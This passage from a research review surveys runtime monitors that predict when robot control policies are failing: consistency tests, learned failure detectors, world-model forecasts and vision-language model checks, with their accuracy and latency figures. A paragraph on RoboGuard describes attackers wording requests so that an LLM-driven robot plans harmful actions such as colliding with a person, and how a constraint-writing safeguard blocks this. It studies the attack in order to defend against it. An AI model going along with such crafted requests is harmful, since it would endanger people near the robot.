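ActProbe reduces the inputs further, to two numbers per chunk. One is the mean squared difference between overlapping actions, and the other is the overall size of the commanded actions, since oversized corrections often precede a failure. A small recurrent network with about 24,000 parameters estimates the probability of failure from the history of these numbers and the task description. Each call takes about 3 milliseconds. Huang and colleagues train the network on runs labelled as successes or failures, so it needs failure data, but it doesn't need access to the policy's internals.

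In simulation, using only the first quarter of each run, ActProbe separated failed from successful runs with an average AUROC of 75.8%, against 71.2% for the best version of SAFE, which uses the policy's internal features. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success, so 50% is chance. Comparing consecutive chunks also worked better than drawing many chunks at each step, which suggests that much of STAC's computation is unnecessary.

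The real-robot result was much weaker. Huang and colleagues trained ActProbe in simulation on one kind of robot, then tested it without retraining on a Unitree humanoid doing two tasks that the probe had not seen. It judged 6 of 12 runs correctly on one task and 5 of 12 on the other. This was better than the alternatives, but about as accurate as random guessing.

A different way to save computation is to keep the score simple and be cleverer about adding up evidence. Gupta (2026), in *How VLAs Fail Differently*, describes a sequential test based on CUSUM, a method from factory quality control. Each reading gets a p-value, roughly the share of calibration scores that are at least as extreme. The test then keeps a running sum:

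S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + [1 if p_t < α, otherwise 0] − α).

With α at 0.05, a suspicious reading adds 0.95 to the sum and an ordinary one subtracts 0.05, but the sum never falls below zero. In normal operation about one reading in 20 is suspicious, so the additions and subtractions balance. If the alarm level is 2.5, three suspicious readings in a row raise the sum from zero to 2.85 and set off the alarm, but three spread over 20 readings do not. Unlike STAC's running total, this sum doesn't grow just because a run is long.

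Gupta says that the test has formal false-alarm bounds, but reports no detection results for it. The bounds may be hard to achieve on a robot, because neighbouring readings are similar and so suspicious ones cluster even when nothing is wrong. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, warn that conformal guarantees do not automatically hold under this kind of dependence.

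### Harmless novelty and smooth failure

All of these monitors rely on the assumptions that failing runs look unfamiliar or inconsistent and that successful ones don't, but either assumption can be false.

A monitor that detects unfamiliar scenes can raise an alarm when the novelty is harmless. In a box-closing experiment, Agia and colleagues changed the size and proportions of the box, and the policy still succeeded in 41% of runs. Three monitors that measured how much the scene resembled earlier ones raised a false alarm on every successful run. STAC, which uses only the policy's actions, raised no alarm on 93% of them.

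FAIL-Detect had similar trouble on the real robot. When Xu and colleagues crumpled the towel beforehand or swapped it for a green one, monitors using thresholds from normal conditions sometimes flagged almost every run. Calibrating on successes from the new conditions helped, but that requires the owner to know about the change in advance and collect successful runs under it. Xu and colleagues argue that many of the flagged successes were slow or jerky and perhaps deserved to count as failures. Even if they are right, an operator will probably switch off a monitor that stops the robot in nearly every run.

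Novelty scores can still carry some information about failure itself. Römer and colleagues grouped their runs by outcome and by whether conditions were normal or altered. On average, FIPER's novelty score was clearly lower for successes in altered conditions than for failures in normal ones. A monitor using the score could still misjudge many individual runs, because this is only a difference in averages.

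Smooth failures, in which the policy steadily does the wrong thing, are harder to detect. When Agia and colleagues chose changes that mostly caused such failures, STAC caught only 44% of the failures. Seligmann and colleagues say that VLA-FAIL can also miss a policy that confidently stops or ignores its instruction, because neither the features nor the actions look odd.

How smoothly a policy fails depends partly on its design. Gupta compared two policies on the same simulated pushing task. VQ-BeT, which chooses from a fixed set of movements, moved jerkily, and its jerkiness predicted failure well (AUROC 0.88). Diffusion Policy moved smoothly whether or not it was failing, so jerkiness predicted its failures slightly worse than chance (0.41). Counting violations of a speed limit, a common safety check in robot code, gave no useful warning for Diffusion Policy (0.41) or a third policy, ACT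 (0.52). The best signal for all three was how often the robot reversed direction, with AUROCs from 0.79 to 0.93. But Gupta computed this signal over complete runs, so the result doesn't show whether it could have revealed a failure in time.

Mahato and Ren examined whether OpenVLA's actions become less stable just before a failure. They covered part of its camera image, which cut its successes from 57 to 17 in 100 simulated runs. Then they altered the input image slightly and measured how much the actions varied. In the failed runs, the actions varied no more in the last 15 steps before the failure than earlier on (AUROC 0.496, where 0.5 is chance).

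Mahato and Ren trained a classifier on OpenVLA's internal activations, using labelled failures. It picked out the same steps with an AUROC of 0.972, but still produced an average of 3.32 separate warnings per run when the image was unaltered. Some of these warnings may have been justified, since the policy often failed with a clear view too. Much of the problem comes from the threshold, which they set so that 5% of individual steps would exceed it. A run has hundreds of steps, so even this low rate produces several warnings per run. Conformal calibration on each run's highest score avoids this, but usually catches fewer failures.

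Smooth motion is an even bigger problem when a failure could physically harm someone. In the hand-avoidance experiment by Wu and colleagues, the arm under blocking execution completed every action chunk, so a consistency test would have had no overlapping chunks to compare. A novelty score that runs only when the policy takes a new picture would not have detected the hand until after the collision. Seligmann and colleagues themselves warn against relying on VLA-FAIL's predictions alone for safety around people.

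## Do labelled failures or predicted futures give better warning?

A monitor trained only on successes has trouble telling a harmless surprise from a real problem. Researchers have tried training the monitor on failed runs as well, or adding a world model, a learned model that predicts what will follow from a proposed action, so that the monitor can judge the action before the robot carries it out. These approaches overlap because predictions are of little use unless the monitor can recognise a bad outcome.

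### Learning from failed runs

In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) trained one failure detector for many tasks. They argue that a general-purpose robot constantly meets unfamiliar tasks, so novelty alone is a poor reason for an alarm.

Like VLA-FAIL, SAFE reads the feature vectors in the VLA's last layer. It condenses the many vectors from each pass through the network into one, for example by averaging. In the version called SAFE-MLP, a small network g scores the vector e_t at each step, a function σ squashes the result to between 0 and 1, and the detector adds up the results so far:

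s_t = σ(g(e_1)) + … + σ(g(e_t)).

Training pushes this sum towards its maximum, t, in failed runs and towards zero in successful ones. The other version, SAFE-LSTM, uses a small recurrent network that remembers earlier steps and outputs a single failure score between 0 and 1. Both versions add less than a millisecond to the policy's computation time. Conformal calibration on successful runs sets their thresholds.

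A detector like this can work on new tasks only if failures in different tasks produce similar features inside the network. In simulation, they sometimes did. When Gu and colleagues plotted the features of the π0-FAST policy, failing runs from different tasks fell into the same region, and one run entered it when the robot dropped a pot. But in that simulator the policy mostly failed in one way, with unstable actions that moved the arm out of view. On a real Franka arm, with 13 tasks that were more varied, the plot showed no such region.

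On simulated tasks held out of training, SAFE-MLP detected failures with an average AUROC of 78.0%, where 50% is chance. The best alternative, which compared each feature vector with stored examples from successes and failures, averaged 73.9%. On the real robot, no method scored above 64% on held-out tasks.

### Labelling when a failure begins

SAFE's training labels don't show when a run went wrong. Someone marks each run as a success or a failure, and the training procedure applies that label to every step. If a robot picks up a carrot perfectly and then misses the bowl, the detector learns to treat the grasp as part of the failure. Marking the moment of failure by hand takes a lot of work, and it isn't always clear when a slow drift became a failure.

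Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, use a crude fix in which the label for a failed run rises in a straight line from 0 at the first step to 1 at the last. They also retrained SAFE-MLP with these labels on simulated runs of OpenVLA. On average, its alarm then came 64% of the way through a failed run instead of 93%, counting a missed failure as 100%, but its balanced accuracy fell from 80% to 69%. Changing only the labels can therefore affect a monitor's behaviour as much as a new design might.

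Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, let the detector search for the moment itself. Their training method makes two comparisons. The comparison between runs takes the highest-scoring step of a failed run and the highest-scoring step of a successful one, and applies the penalty

max(0, m − highest score in the failed run + highest score in the successful run),

where m is a margin. The penalty disappears once the failed run's peak is higher by at least m. Nothing in the formula fixes where the peak should be, so the detector is free to give the perfect grasp a low score.

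The comparison within a failed run treats the step where the score rises most sharply as the start of the failure, and pushes the average score after that step above the average before it. Early in training the sharpest rise is arbitrary, so Park and colleagues add this comparison only after the first 50 of 300 training rounds.

Most of the benefit comes from the comparison between runs. On OpenVLA in simulation, balanced accuracy was 83% with only the comparison between runs, 58% with only the comparison within runs, and 84% with both. The full method scored 19 percentage points higher than a version that applied the run's label to every step.

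To check the estimated starting points, Park and colleagues had GPT-5.2, a general-purpose AI model, mark where each failure began in videos of the failed runs. For OpenVLA, the sharpest rise came 41.7% of the way through the run on average, and GPT-5.2's mark came at 40.1%. For π0, the figures were 47.0% and 47.8%. But the averages could agree even if the two estimates differed widely on individual runs. Four researchers accepted GPT-5.2's marks in 90.7% of their ratings, but they saw each mark before judging it, which makes agreement more likely.

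The definition of the starting point is also a problem for preventing failures. GPT-5.2 was instructed to mark the earliest frame in which an irreversible mistake appears or the robot's behaviour becomes clearly unrecoverable, so an alarm at that frame is almost by definition too late to prevent the failure.

Hide-and-Seek's alarms came before the mark by an average of 2% to 8% of the run's length. That would be 10 to 42 steps in the 535-step failed runs that Liu and colleagues recorded on the same simulated tasks, or roughly half a second to two seconds at 20 steps a second. SAFE-MLP's alarms came after the mark on average in three of four settings, by 27% of the run in one of them. These averages exclude failures that the monitor missed.

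Park and colleagues also tested the detector on a real xArm 6 robot with two groups of tasks. On held-out tasks, its balanced accuracy was 91% and 97%, compared with 80% and 88% for SAFE-MLP. These results are strong, but each held-out set had only 40 runs, and the false-alarm targets of 15% to 25% would be too high for most households. The detector takes about a millisecond per step.

The same score can also help the policy choose its actions. When π0 proposed several action chunks at each decision and the robot executed the one with the lowest failure score, the success rate in simulation rose from 83.4% to 87.4%.

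### Measuring progress instead of failure

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, avoid the labelling problem by training only on successes. In a successful run of T steps, the share of the task remaining at step t is 1 − t/T, so every step gets a label without human effort. A linear probe, which is just a weighted sum of the VLA's internal activations, learns to estimate this share. The monitor compares the estimate with the schedule of an average successful run, whose length is μ:

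score = estimated share remaining − (1 − t/μ).

If successful runs take 200 steps on average, half of the task should remain at step 100. If the probe estimates that 80% remains, the score is 0.3. The monitor raises an alarm when the robot falls too far behind schedule.

The probe has about 2,000 parameters and takes 0.026 milliseconds. Bhardwaj and colleagues compared it with other monitors on six simulated tasks, using the policy π0.5. The table gives AUROC for whole runs.

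| Monitor | Training runs | All tasks seen in training | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect (logpZO) | Successes | 0.904 | 0.634 |
| Progress Probes | Successes | 0.909 | 0.900 |
| SAFE-MLP | Successes and failures | 0.930 | 0.896 |

The novelty score is almost as good as the others on familiar tasks but loses most of its value on new ones. SAFE-MLP does much better on new tasks, which supports using labelled failures, but the progress probe does equally well without them. SAFE-MLP is still better at identifying the individual steps at which a held-out task is failing, with an AUROC of 0.866 against the probe's 0.794.

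On a real Franka arm, the probe's step-by-step AUROC was 0.87 for stacking blocks but 0.26, far worse than chance, for pouring coffee beans without spilling any. Beans can spill while the robot's movements look normal, and a few beans take up little of the image. Bhardwaj and colleagues report an average of 0.78 and rank their probe first, but the plain mean of their six task results is 0.72, which puts the probe behind FAIL-Detect at 0.76. Each task had only 20 runs, so neither ranking is reliable.

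### Scores that work partly as clocks

Many of these experiments use LIBERO-10, a set of ten long simulated tasks. The simulator ends a run as soon as the robot succeeds but lets a failing run continue until the time limit. Gu and colleagues point out that a detector could therefore separate failures from successes perfectly just by counting steps.

SAFE-MLP's running sum is especially vulnerable to this, as STAC's running total was. Suppose every step adds 0.1 to the sum, however well the robot is doing. A success that ends after 200 steps scores 20 and a failure that lasts 500 steps scores 50, so any threshold between those scores appears to detect failure perfectly. Longer failures can also inflate the results of scores that don't accumulate, because a longer run has more chances to produce one high reading.

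Gu and colleagues dealt with this by scoring each LIBERO run of a task only up to the length of the shortest run. On the real robot, they made all runs of a task the same length. Cutting the runs makes the comparison fairer, but it also removes any failure that begins after the fastest success would have finished.

The progress score depends directly on elapsed time. If successful runs average 200 steps, the schedule at step 300 is 1 − 300/200 = −0.5, so the score is 0.5 even if the probe estimates that the task is finished. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe no correction for run length, so part of their probe's accuracy may come from elapsed time. Comparing the probe with a plain timer would show how much.

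Lateness is evidence that a task has failed, but an ordinary timer can detect it, and only after the robot should have finished. With a threshold that allowed 5% false alarms, the progress probe caught none of the failures in the first quarter of the run and 19% by the halfway point.

### Thresholds in new conditions

A detector may rank runs well but still raise alarms at the wrong threshold. Gu and colleagues calibrated SAFE's thresholds on familiar tasks and tested them on new ones, where the conformal bound no longer holds. False alarms exceeded the target on three of five benchmarks.

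In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) keep SAFE's detector and its practice of labelling every step with the run's outcome, but change the data. They add distracting objects or clutter to a scene, or reword the instruction, and run the policy again. They add these altered runs to both the training set and the calibration set. This requires developers to guess what kinds of change the robot will meet.

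On a physical robot running π0, SAFECAST raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, to 0.54 from SAFE's 0.41. Flagging every run as a failure would have scored 0.73, because more than half of the runs failed. With π0-FAST, SAFECAST scored 0.81, above both SAFE (0.75) and flagging every run (0.77). Rajaprakash and colleagues also report that a detector trained in simulation and calibrated on physical runs did better than one trained on physical runs. If this holds up elsewhere, developers could collect most of their failures in simulation, without damaging equipment.

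### One cycle of prediction

The monitors described so far evaluate a run using the observations the policy has already received. ReAP also evaluates what the robot is about to do, such as set a mug down too close to the edge of a shelf.

The cycle starts when DINOv2, a pretrained image network, turns the camera images into a large set of features. A smaller network then compresses these features into a list of 256 numbers, z_t. Liu and colleagues train this smaller network on both successful and failed runs so that z_t keeps the details that matter for failure. A detector then turns z_t into a risk score for the present scene. The score is low here because the mug is still safely in the gripper.

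Next, ReAP's world model takes the first H actions the policy proposes and predicts how z_t will change once the robot has carried them out. H is 10 for policies that output action chunks. The model predicts the change over all H actions at once, without generating an image of the future scene. ReAP then adds this change to z_t to estimate z_(t+H).

The same detector then scores this predicted state. If the world model has captured the effect of the movement, the predicted risk is high even though the mug is still in the gripper. ReAP raises an alarm if either the present risk or the predicted risk exceeds its own threshold.

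Liu and colleagues describe two other predictive monitors from 2026. Foresight builds its world model on V-JEPA 2, a network pretrained on video, and its failure detector uses all the states predicted so far in the run. ContactGuard learns its world model from unlabelled robot runs and adds a linear classifier trained on labelled grasps. When the gripper is about to close, ContactGuard predicts the state after contact and scores it. It can therefore warn before the gripper touches the object, but the contact is an ordinary grasp, not a collision with a person.

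### How early the warnings come

In four simulated settings, ReAP beat all the monitors it was compared with on time-weighted accuracy, a metric that Römer and colleagues proposed for FIPER. Its scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.78, and the best competitor's from 0.58 to 0.76. For the LIBERO-10 runs, Liu and colleagues also had an AI model, Qwen3.5-9B, mark where each failure began. The table shows their results for π0. Diff-DAgger measures uncertainty with the policy's own training objective. The false-alarm rates are derived from the other reported figures.

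| Monitor | Failures caught | False alarms | Average alarm, as a share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diff-DAgger | 99% | 93% | 12.0% before the failure began |
| STAC | 94% | 78% | 7.6% before |
| ReAP | 78% | 5% | 4.5% before |
| SAFE-MLP | 84% | 11% | 1.9% after |
| SAFE-LSTM | 90% | 16% | 5.7% after |
| FIPER | 85% | 12% | 17.7% after |

The early warnings in the first two rows mean little, because both monitors also raised alarms in most successful runs. ReAP is the only monitor in the table that warned early on average without many false alarms, though it missed the most failures. In a 535-step run, its average lead is about 24 steps, or 1.2 seconds at 20 steps a second. With OpenVLA, the lead was 8.1% of the run, but at one of the settings tested, ReAP raised false alarms in 21 of 75 successful runs.

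It is less clear that the early warnings come from looking ahead. When Liu and colleagues varied the prediction horizon for π0, the predictor's average alarm came 46.4% of the way through a failed run with a horizon of 1 step, 46.1% with 10 steps and 47.9% with 30 steps. If looking ahead were the main source of the early alarms, a tenfold increase in the horizon should have made more difference.

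With OpenVLA, which outputs one action at a time, ReAP's predictor looks only one step ahead. In one test it still caught 17 failures that the detector of present risk missed. The predictor may be useful mainly because it takes the proposed action into account, however far ahead it looks. Two alarms also help ReAP catch more failures sooner, but as with VLA-FAIL, they can double the false-alarm rate.

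These warning times all come from simulation. Liu and colleagues also ran ReAP live on a real two-armed robot that folded cloth, stacked plates and picked up cubes, with 40 test runs per task. Its balanced accuracy was 71%, 90% and 80%, compared with 69%, 89% and 68% for SAFE-MLP. But the system only recorded the alarms and let the robot continue, so the experiment doesn't show whether stopping at the alarm would have saved the task.

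### The cost of looking ahead

Predicting adds computing time. ReAP's predictor adds 14 milliseconds to π0.5's 67 on an A800 graphics card. Liu and colleagues cite 19 milliseconds for ContactGuard on an RTX 5090 and 184 for Foresight on an H200, and neither figure includes the policy's own computing time. The hardware and tasks differ too much to rank the three methods fairly by speed.

The delay matters most if the monitor has to approve each action chunk before the robot moves. A slow predictor can then delay the robot's reaction to surprises while helping it foresee its own mistakes. In the earlier example of blocking execution, adding 0.184 seconds to every computation would raise the worst-case reaction time from 0.88 to about 1.25 seconds, while adding 0.014 seconds would raise it to only 0.91.

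The predictions can also be wrong. When Liu and colleagues fed ReAP's world model the actions from a different run of the same task, its prediction error rose by only 7%. This suggests that its forecasts depend much more on the current scene than on the proposed actions. The actions still affected the alarms, since the same swap lowered the predictor's time-weighted accuracy from 0.68 to 0.62.

Liu and colleagues' predictor still needed labelled failures to give useful warnings. When they trained it only to forecast the next state accurately, its time-weighted accuracy was 0.49, about the same as for a monitor that never raises an alarm. Training it only on failure labels gave 0.64, and combining the two gave 0.68.

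Like other monitors trained on labelled failures, ReAP is less accurate on new tasks. Its balanced accuracy was 77% when Liu and colleagues trained it on all ten LIBERO-10 tasks, but 68% when they held three out. They recalibrated the thresholds on successes from the new tasks, so thresholds alone cannot explain the drop. SAFE-MLP reached 65% with the same three tasks held out.

For human safety, how often a monitor gets new information may matter more than how far ahead it predicts. SAFE, Hide-and-Seek and Progress Probes all read the policy's internal features, so if a hand appears in the middle of an action chunk, they can detect it no sooner than the policy does. ReAP's predictor has the same limitation, and it forecasts the effects of the robot's actions, not a person's next movement.

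ReAP's detector of present risk avoids this delay. It needs about 10 milliseconds per image and runs on a separate computer without waiting for the policy, so it could in principle react to a hand within one or two camera frames. However, its training examples of risk were badly folded cloth and dropped cubes, and Liu and colleagues did not test whether it would give a high score to a hand in the robot's path.

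## Can vision-language models monitor a robot despite their delay?

If a robot hands someone a kitchen knife blade first, none of the monitors described so far would be likely to raise an alarm. The arm moves smoothly, the policy's successive plans are consistent, and its training data may include many knives and hands. A vision-language model might raise an alarm, because it was trained on vast amounts of text and images, some of it about how people get hurt. It takes images and a written question, answers in text, and needs no recordings of this robot's failures.

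*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov et al., 2025) tested this kind of common sense with short scenarios based on American hospital injury reports. In one, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. Given four possible injuries, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 picked the right one 92.3% of the time on average. The top models scored only 74% when asked how a proposed action would change the risk, which is closer to what a robot's monitor has to judge.

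Vision-language models are slow. Agia and colleagues waited an average of 14.0 seconds for GPT-4o to answer a question about a video of a robot. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) reports response times for two text models queried over the internet from a drone's computer. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-3.5 Turbo took 3.10 seconds on average and GPT-4 took 18.88. The robot standards assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres a second, which is about 5 metres in the time GPT-3.5 Turbo took and 30 metres in the time GPT-4 took. *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey by Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), warns that such delays can make a correct safety decision useless. Researchers have tried several ways to use a model's judgement without making the robot wait for it.

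### Saving the slow model for slow failures

Sentinel uses its consistency test, STAC, to detect erratic behaviour and a vision-language model only to detect when the robot fails to make progress, which is less urgent. The model receives a description of the task, a video made from the camera images so far, the elapsed time and the time limit. It can use the two times to judge whether a slow robot will still finish. It writes out its reasoning, then gives a verdict of "ok" or "failure".

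In Agia and colleagues' box-closing task, GPT-4o needed video to tell failures from successes. Given a single image, it flagged every run, successful or not. Given video, it flagged 77% of the failures and 9% of the successes. In the tests where most failures were smooth, STAC alone caught only 44% of them. Adding the vision-language model raised that share to 93% but also increased the false-alarm rate by 7 percentage points.

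On the real chair-pushing robot, the model alone caught 9 of 10 failures and raised no false alarms. Its alarms came an average of 12.9 seconds into the run, about 3 seconds later than STAC's. These times seem to measure how much of the run the model needed to detect the failure, excluding the 14-second wait for its answer. If so, the robot would get the alarm about 27 seconds into the run.

Some smooth failures need to be caught sooner than that, though. If an arm moves steadily towards someone's hand, STAC detects nothing, and only the slow model could raise an alarm. Agia and colleagues acknowledge that their two categories may not cover every failure.

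### Keeping options open while the model answers

Sinha and colleagues' system, AESOP, runs the slow model only when something unusual appears. An object detector describes what the drone's camera sees, and a small language model turns the description into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar descriptions get similar lists. AESOP compares the new embedding with those from earlier, normal flights. If the new embedding differs from them more than 95% of normal embeddings do, AESOP treats the scene as an anomaly. Describing the scene and computing the embedding take about 0.05 seconds on the drone's own computer.

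When the fast detector flags an anomaly, a larger language model decides whether the drone needs a fallback and, if so, which one. This second check helps with harmless novelties, which cause many false alarms in simpler monitors. In one test flight, a keyboard on the ground set off the fast detector, and the larger model correctly let the drone land.

While the model is working, the drone must not fly into a position from which it can no longer reach a fallback. Its controller therefore plans a path to each one, for example to a car park and to an open field, and requires all these paths to begin with the same commands:

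u_i(t + k) = u_j(t + k) for every pair of fallbacks i and j, and every step k up to K.

Here u_i is the command on the path to fallback i, and K is the longest time the model may take to answer. Because the paths separate only after K steps, every fallback is still reachable when the answer arrives. In practice the drone slows down and descends, since it has more options at low speed.

In all 500 simulated scenarios, the drone reached the fallback that the model had chosen. Differences in the control method alone reduced the success rate to 23% for a version that planned fallbacks but ignored the model's delay, and to 15% for one that started planning only after detecting the danger.

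The guarantee holds only if the model answers within K. The simulation allowed 1.5 seconds, which is half of GPT-3.5 Turbo's average delay and less than a tenth of GPT-4's. A developer can choose a larger K, but the longer the drone has to keep every fallback available, the less useful flying it can do. Sinha and colleagues leave open whether the system could choose a fallback by itself if the answer comes too late.

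The choice of fallback may also be wrong, even if the robot reaches it. In written scenarios about an air taxi, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones. A danger that resembles an ordinary scene would never reach GPT-4.

### Preparing before the alarm

In *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025) present FORTRESS, a system that does its slow reasoning during normal flight, before an alarm. One model takes 5.8 seconds to mark possible landing places in the camera image, such as empty flat roofs. Another lists dangers that might be present, such as high temperature or nearby people, in 3.7 to 15.7 seconds depending on which model is used. FORTRESS stores the results. When a separate monitor raises the alarm, FORTRESS takes 0.011 seconds to check a scene for danger and an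 average of 1.28 seconds to plan a safe path.

The quick check measures how close a description of the scene is to each stored danger:

distance = 1 − (e · e_φ) / (‖e‖ ‖e_φ‖).

Here e is the embedding of the description and e_φ is the embedding of a danger, such as "worker injury". The distance is zero if the two point in the same direction. FORTRESS sets a threshold for each danger so that only a small, chosen share of descriptions from safe operation fall below it. Any description below the threshold counts as unsafe. With this method, a four-legged ANYmal robot in a room under construction could treat a ladder as harmless but a person on a ladder as a hazard, although its records contained no such accidents.

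This check's accuracy varied with the embedding model. On the ANYmal data, balanced accuracy was 90% with one model and 73% and 66% with two others, but the model that did best there did worst of the three on scenarios about boats. A developer would therefore need examples of danger from the robot's own surroundings to choose a suitable model. o4-mini, a slow reasoning model, caught every unsafe description when asked about each one, compared with 82% for the best version of FORTRESS. But o4-mini also flagged 30% of the safe descriptions, while FORTRESS flagged 2%.

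Even with this preparation, FORTRESS takes 1.29 seconds after the alarm to finish a plan, long enough for a person to walk 2 metres. Its avoidance zones also have a fixed size and position, so they suit a burning roof better than a person crossing a room. Ganai and colleagues leave moving obstacles to future work.

### Having the model write the check

A model can also write a program that does the checking. *Code-as-Monitor* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) divides a task into sub-goals. At the start of each one, GPT-4o lists the conditions that must hold and writes a short program to test them. For example, if a robot has to carry a lobster to the stove in a pan, the pan must stay level. A vision model picks out a few points on the pan, and a tracking program follows them from image to image. Three points define a plane, so the program can keep calculating the pan's tilt without calling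 GPT-4o again. If the tilt exceeds a set limit, such as 15 degrees, the robot stops and GPT-4o makes a new plan.

Zhou and colleagues compared Code-as-Monitor with DoReMi, an earlier method that repeatedly queries a vision-language model about whether anything has gone wrong. In a simulated tea-pouring task, the robot succeeded in 10% to 20% of runs without a monitor, depending on how they disturbed the teapot, and in 30% to 50% with Code-as-Monitor. It did worse with DoReMi than without a monitor, never succeeding, because the model estimated the teapot's tilt incorrectly from single images. On a real arm, while people moved or removed the objects it was handling, the average success rate was 95% with Code-as-Monitor and 74% with DoReMi.

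All these figures measure completed tasks, and Zhou and colleagues chose not to measure how accurately the code detected failures. The code also covers only events that GPT-4o predicted. It tracks points selected at the start of a sub-goal, so it probably won't react to a hand that enters the scene later.

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to whole plans. The robot uses a language model to turn a written request into a list of steps, such as "go to region 2". An attacker can word the request so that this model accepts something harmful, such as running into a person. The safeguard, RoboGuard, is a second language model that is not given the request. It receives a map of nearby places and objects and three general rules: respect privacy, harm nobody and avoid hazardous areas.

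The second model uses these to write constraints in temporal logic, a formal language for conditions such as "never enter region 2". A conventional program then checks the plan step by step and rejects it if it breaks a constraint. In simulation, specially worded requests produced unsafe plans 92.3% of the time without RoboGuard and 2.3% of the time with it. When the attacker could also see RoboGuard's internal workings, the rate was 5.2%. On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard blocked all 35 harmful requests, but with so few requests, the true failure rate could still be about 8%.

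The program enforces the constraints exactly, so the remaining failures come from constraints that are missing or wrong. Some cases required subtle judgement, such as recognising that a hammer can be a weapon. An inaccurate map would also cause failures. When Ravichandran and colleagues told the robot to find a person and collide with them, the map showed nobody at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. Once the person appeared on the map, RoboGuard added a constraint and stopped the attack.

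Each such update needs a new query to GPT-4o. Ravichandran and colleagues report that each query uses about 4,300 tokens (units of text). They do not report how long a query takes, but step-by-step reasoning of this length probably takes seconds. That is fast enough to reject a plan to drive across an office, but too slow to respond if someone steps out from behind a door.

### Adjusting the caution of a fast filter

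In *Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, Chen and Chandra (2026) use a vision-language model to adjust a wheeled robot's safety filter throughout its journey. In their system, AlphaAdj, the filter corrects the robot's velocity every 0.0167 seconds, based on distances and speeds. One parameter, α, controls how quickly the robot may approach an obstacle. Alongside the filter, the model rates from 0 to 1 how strongly the robot should yield to whatever is ahead. A higher rating lowers α, so the robot keeps its distance.

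The ratings arrive after an average of 0.158 seconds, far sooner than the answers from the larger models above. AlphaAdj uses a fairly small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on a local computer, and doesn't wait for it to write a full answer. Before a language model writes anything, it assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. AlphaAdj reads the probabilities P(d) of the digits 0 to 9 in the first decimal place and takes their average:

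s = (1/10) × Σ d × P(d) / Σ P(d).

If the model gives the digit 5 a probability of 60% and the digit 6 a probability of 40%, the rating is 0.54.

In simulation, Chen and Chandra put either a person or a harmless object in the same place. The robot passed the person at 1.55 metres and the object at 1.14 metres. Without the model, it passed both at 0.96 metres. The extra room helped in a test where the person stood still, then began walking at 0.4 metres a second as the robot approached. The robot avoided contact in every trial with AlphaAdj but hit the person when the filter worked alone.

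When the person was walking across the robot's path from the start, the filter alone led to collisions at slow walking speeds, between 0.7 and 0.9 metres a second. AlphaAdj avoided collisions up to 0.85 metres a second. Chen and Chandra selected the successful cases of delayed movement from a wider range of conditions, so those cases don't show how often the extra room would prevent a collision.

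AlphaAdj could help in these tests because the person was in view before the danger arose. The model's rating cannot help if a hazard appears and strikes within the model's delay. AlphaAdj captures an image for the model every 0.083 seconds, so with an average delay, a new hazard can take about 0.24 seconds to affect α, or 0.33 if the computer processes only one image at a time. The worst case is longer. A person walks 40 to 50 centimetres in 0.33 seconds. The filter can still react to the person as an obstacle almost at once, but it uses the level of caution set for the earlier scene.

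Chen and Chandra limit the harm from a late or mistaken rating. They cap α according to distance and speed, so the model can make the robot more cautious than the filter alone, but never less. If the latest rating is more than 1.8 seconds old, the filter ignores it and uses the cap.

This protection works for collisions because the filter can measure distance, but not for dangers that only the model can recognise. For example, a small child might reach for a cup of hot coffee that a robot is holding out to an adult. If all the distances are within the filter's limits, nothing will stop the robot from handing the child the coffee before the model answers.

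A larger model might recognise such dangers more reliably, but it would take longer to respond. On five matched pairs of images, GPT-5.6 rated people 0.80 higher than objects on average, while the small model rated them only 0.14 higher. Chen and Chandra ran GPT-5.6 offline because the leading models of 2026 are still too slow for their system.

### Finding the last moment to intervene

Jindal and colleagues also tested whether models can judge when to act. Their benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, includes 287 realistic videos, each 5 to 10 seconds long, which a video generator produced from injury reports. Someone could realistically get hurt in 94 of them. The others show no realistic risk, though some could be mistaken for dangerous. One question requires models to give the last intervention time, which is the last moment at which a humanoid robot could have prevented the injury.

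Jindal and colleagues had five people answer the same questions and used the average of the times they gave as the correct answer. They kept only videos for which those times had a standard deviation below 1 second. They scored each model by its average error in seconds and by how often its answer fell within half a second of the human average.

Gemini 2.5 Pro missed the correct moment by an average of 0.75 seconds and came within half a second in 56% of the videos. By comparison, always guessing the midpoint of an 8-second video would give an average error of 2 seconds if the correct moments were spread evenly. Other models' results varied widely, and some had trouble recognising the danger. GPT-5's accuracy at recognising risks was 40% lower for videos than for written scenarios, and Claude Opus 4.1's was 27% lower.

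An error of 0.75 seconds is large for a robot near people. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, a robot arm that usually avoided a hand never did so when its reaction time was about that much longer. The main scores also don't distinguish early answers from late ones, so an answer 0.4 seconds after the last useful moment counts as correct, even though a robot that waited that long would fail to prevent the injury. Jindal and colleagues compared early and late answers separately and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to choose an earlier moment than GPT-5.

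Accuracy on recorded videos also doesn't show whether a model can answer in time. The recording shows how the danger develops, so a model can work backwards from the injury, and its score doesn't depend on how long it takes to answer. A robot sees only what has happened so far. If the last chance to intervene comes 4 seconds into a scene and the model needs 3.1 seconds to answer, the robot has to send its question within the first 0.9 seconds, perhaps before anything looks dangerous. Smaller models answer faster, but GPT-5 mini was 20% less accurate than GPT-5 at recognising risks even in written scenarios.

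## What does a shield built from a formal model guarantee?

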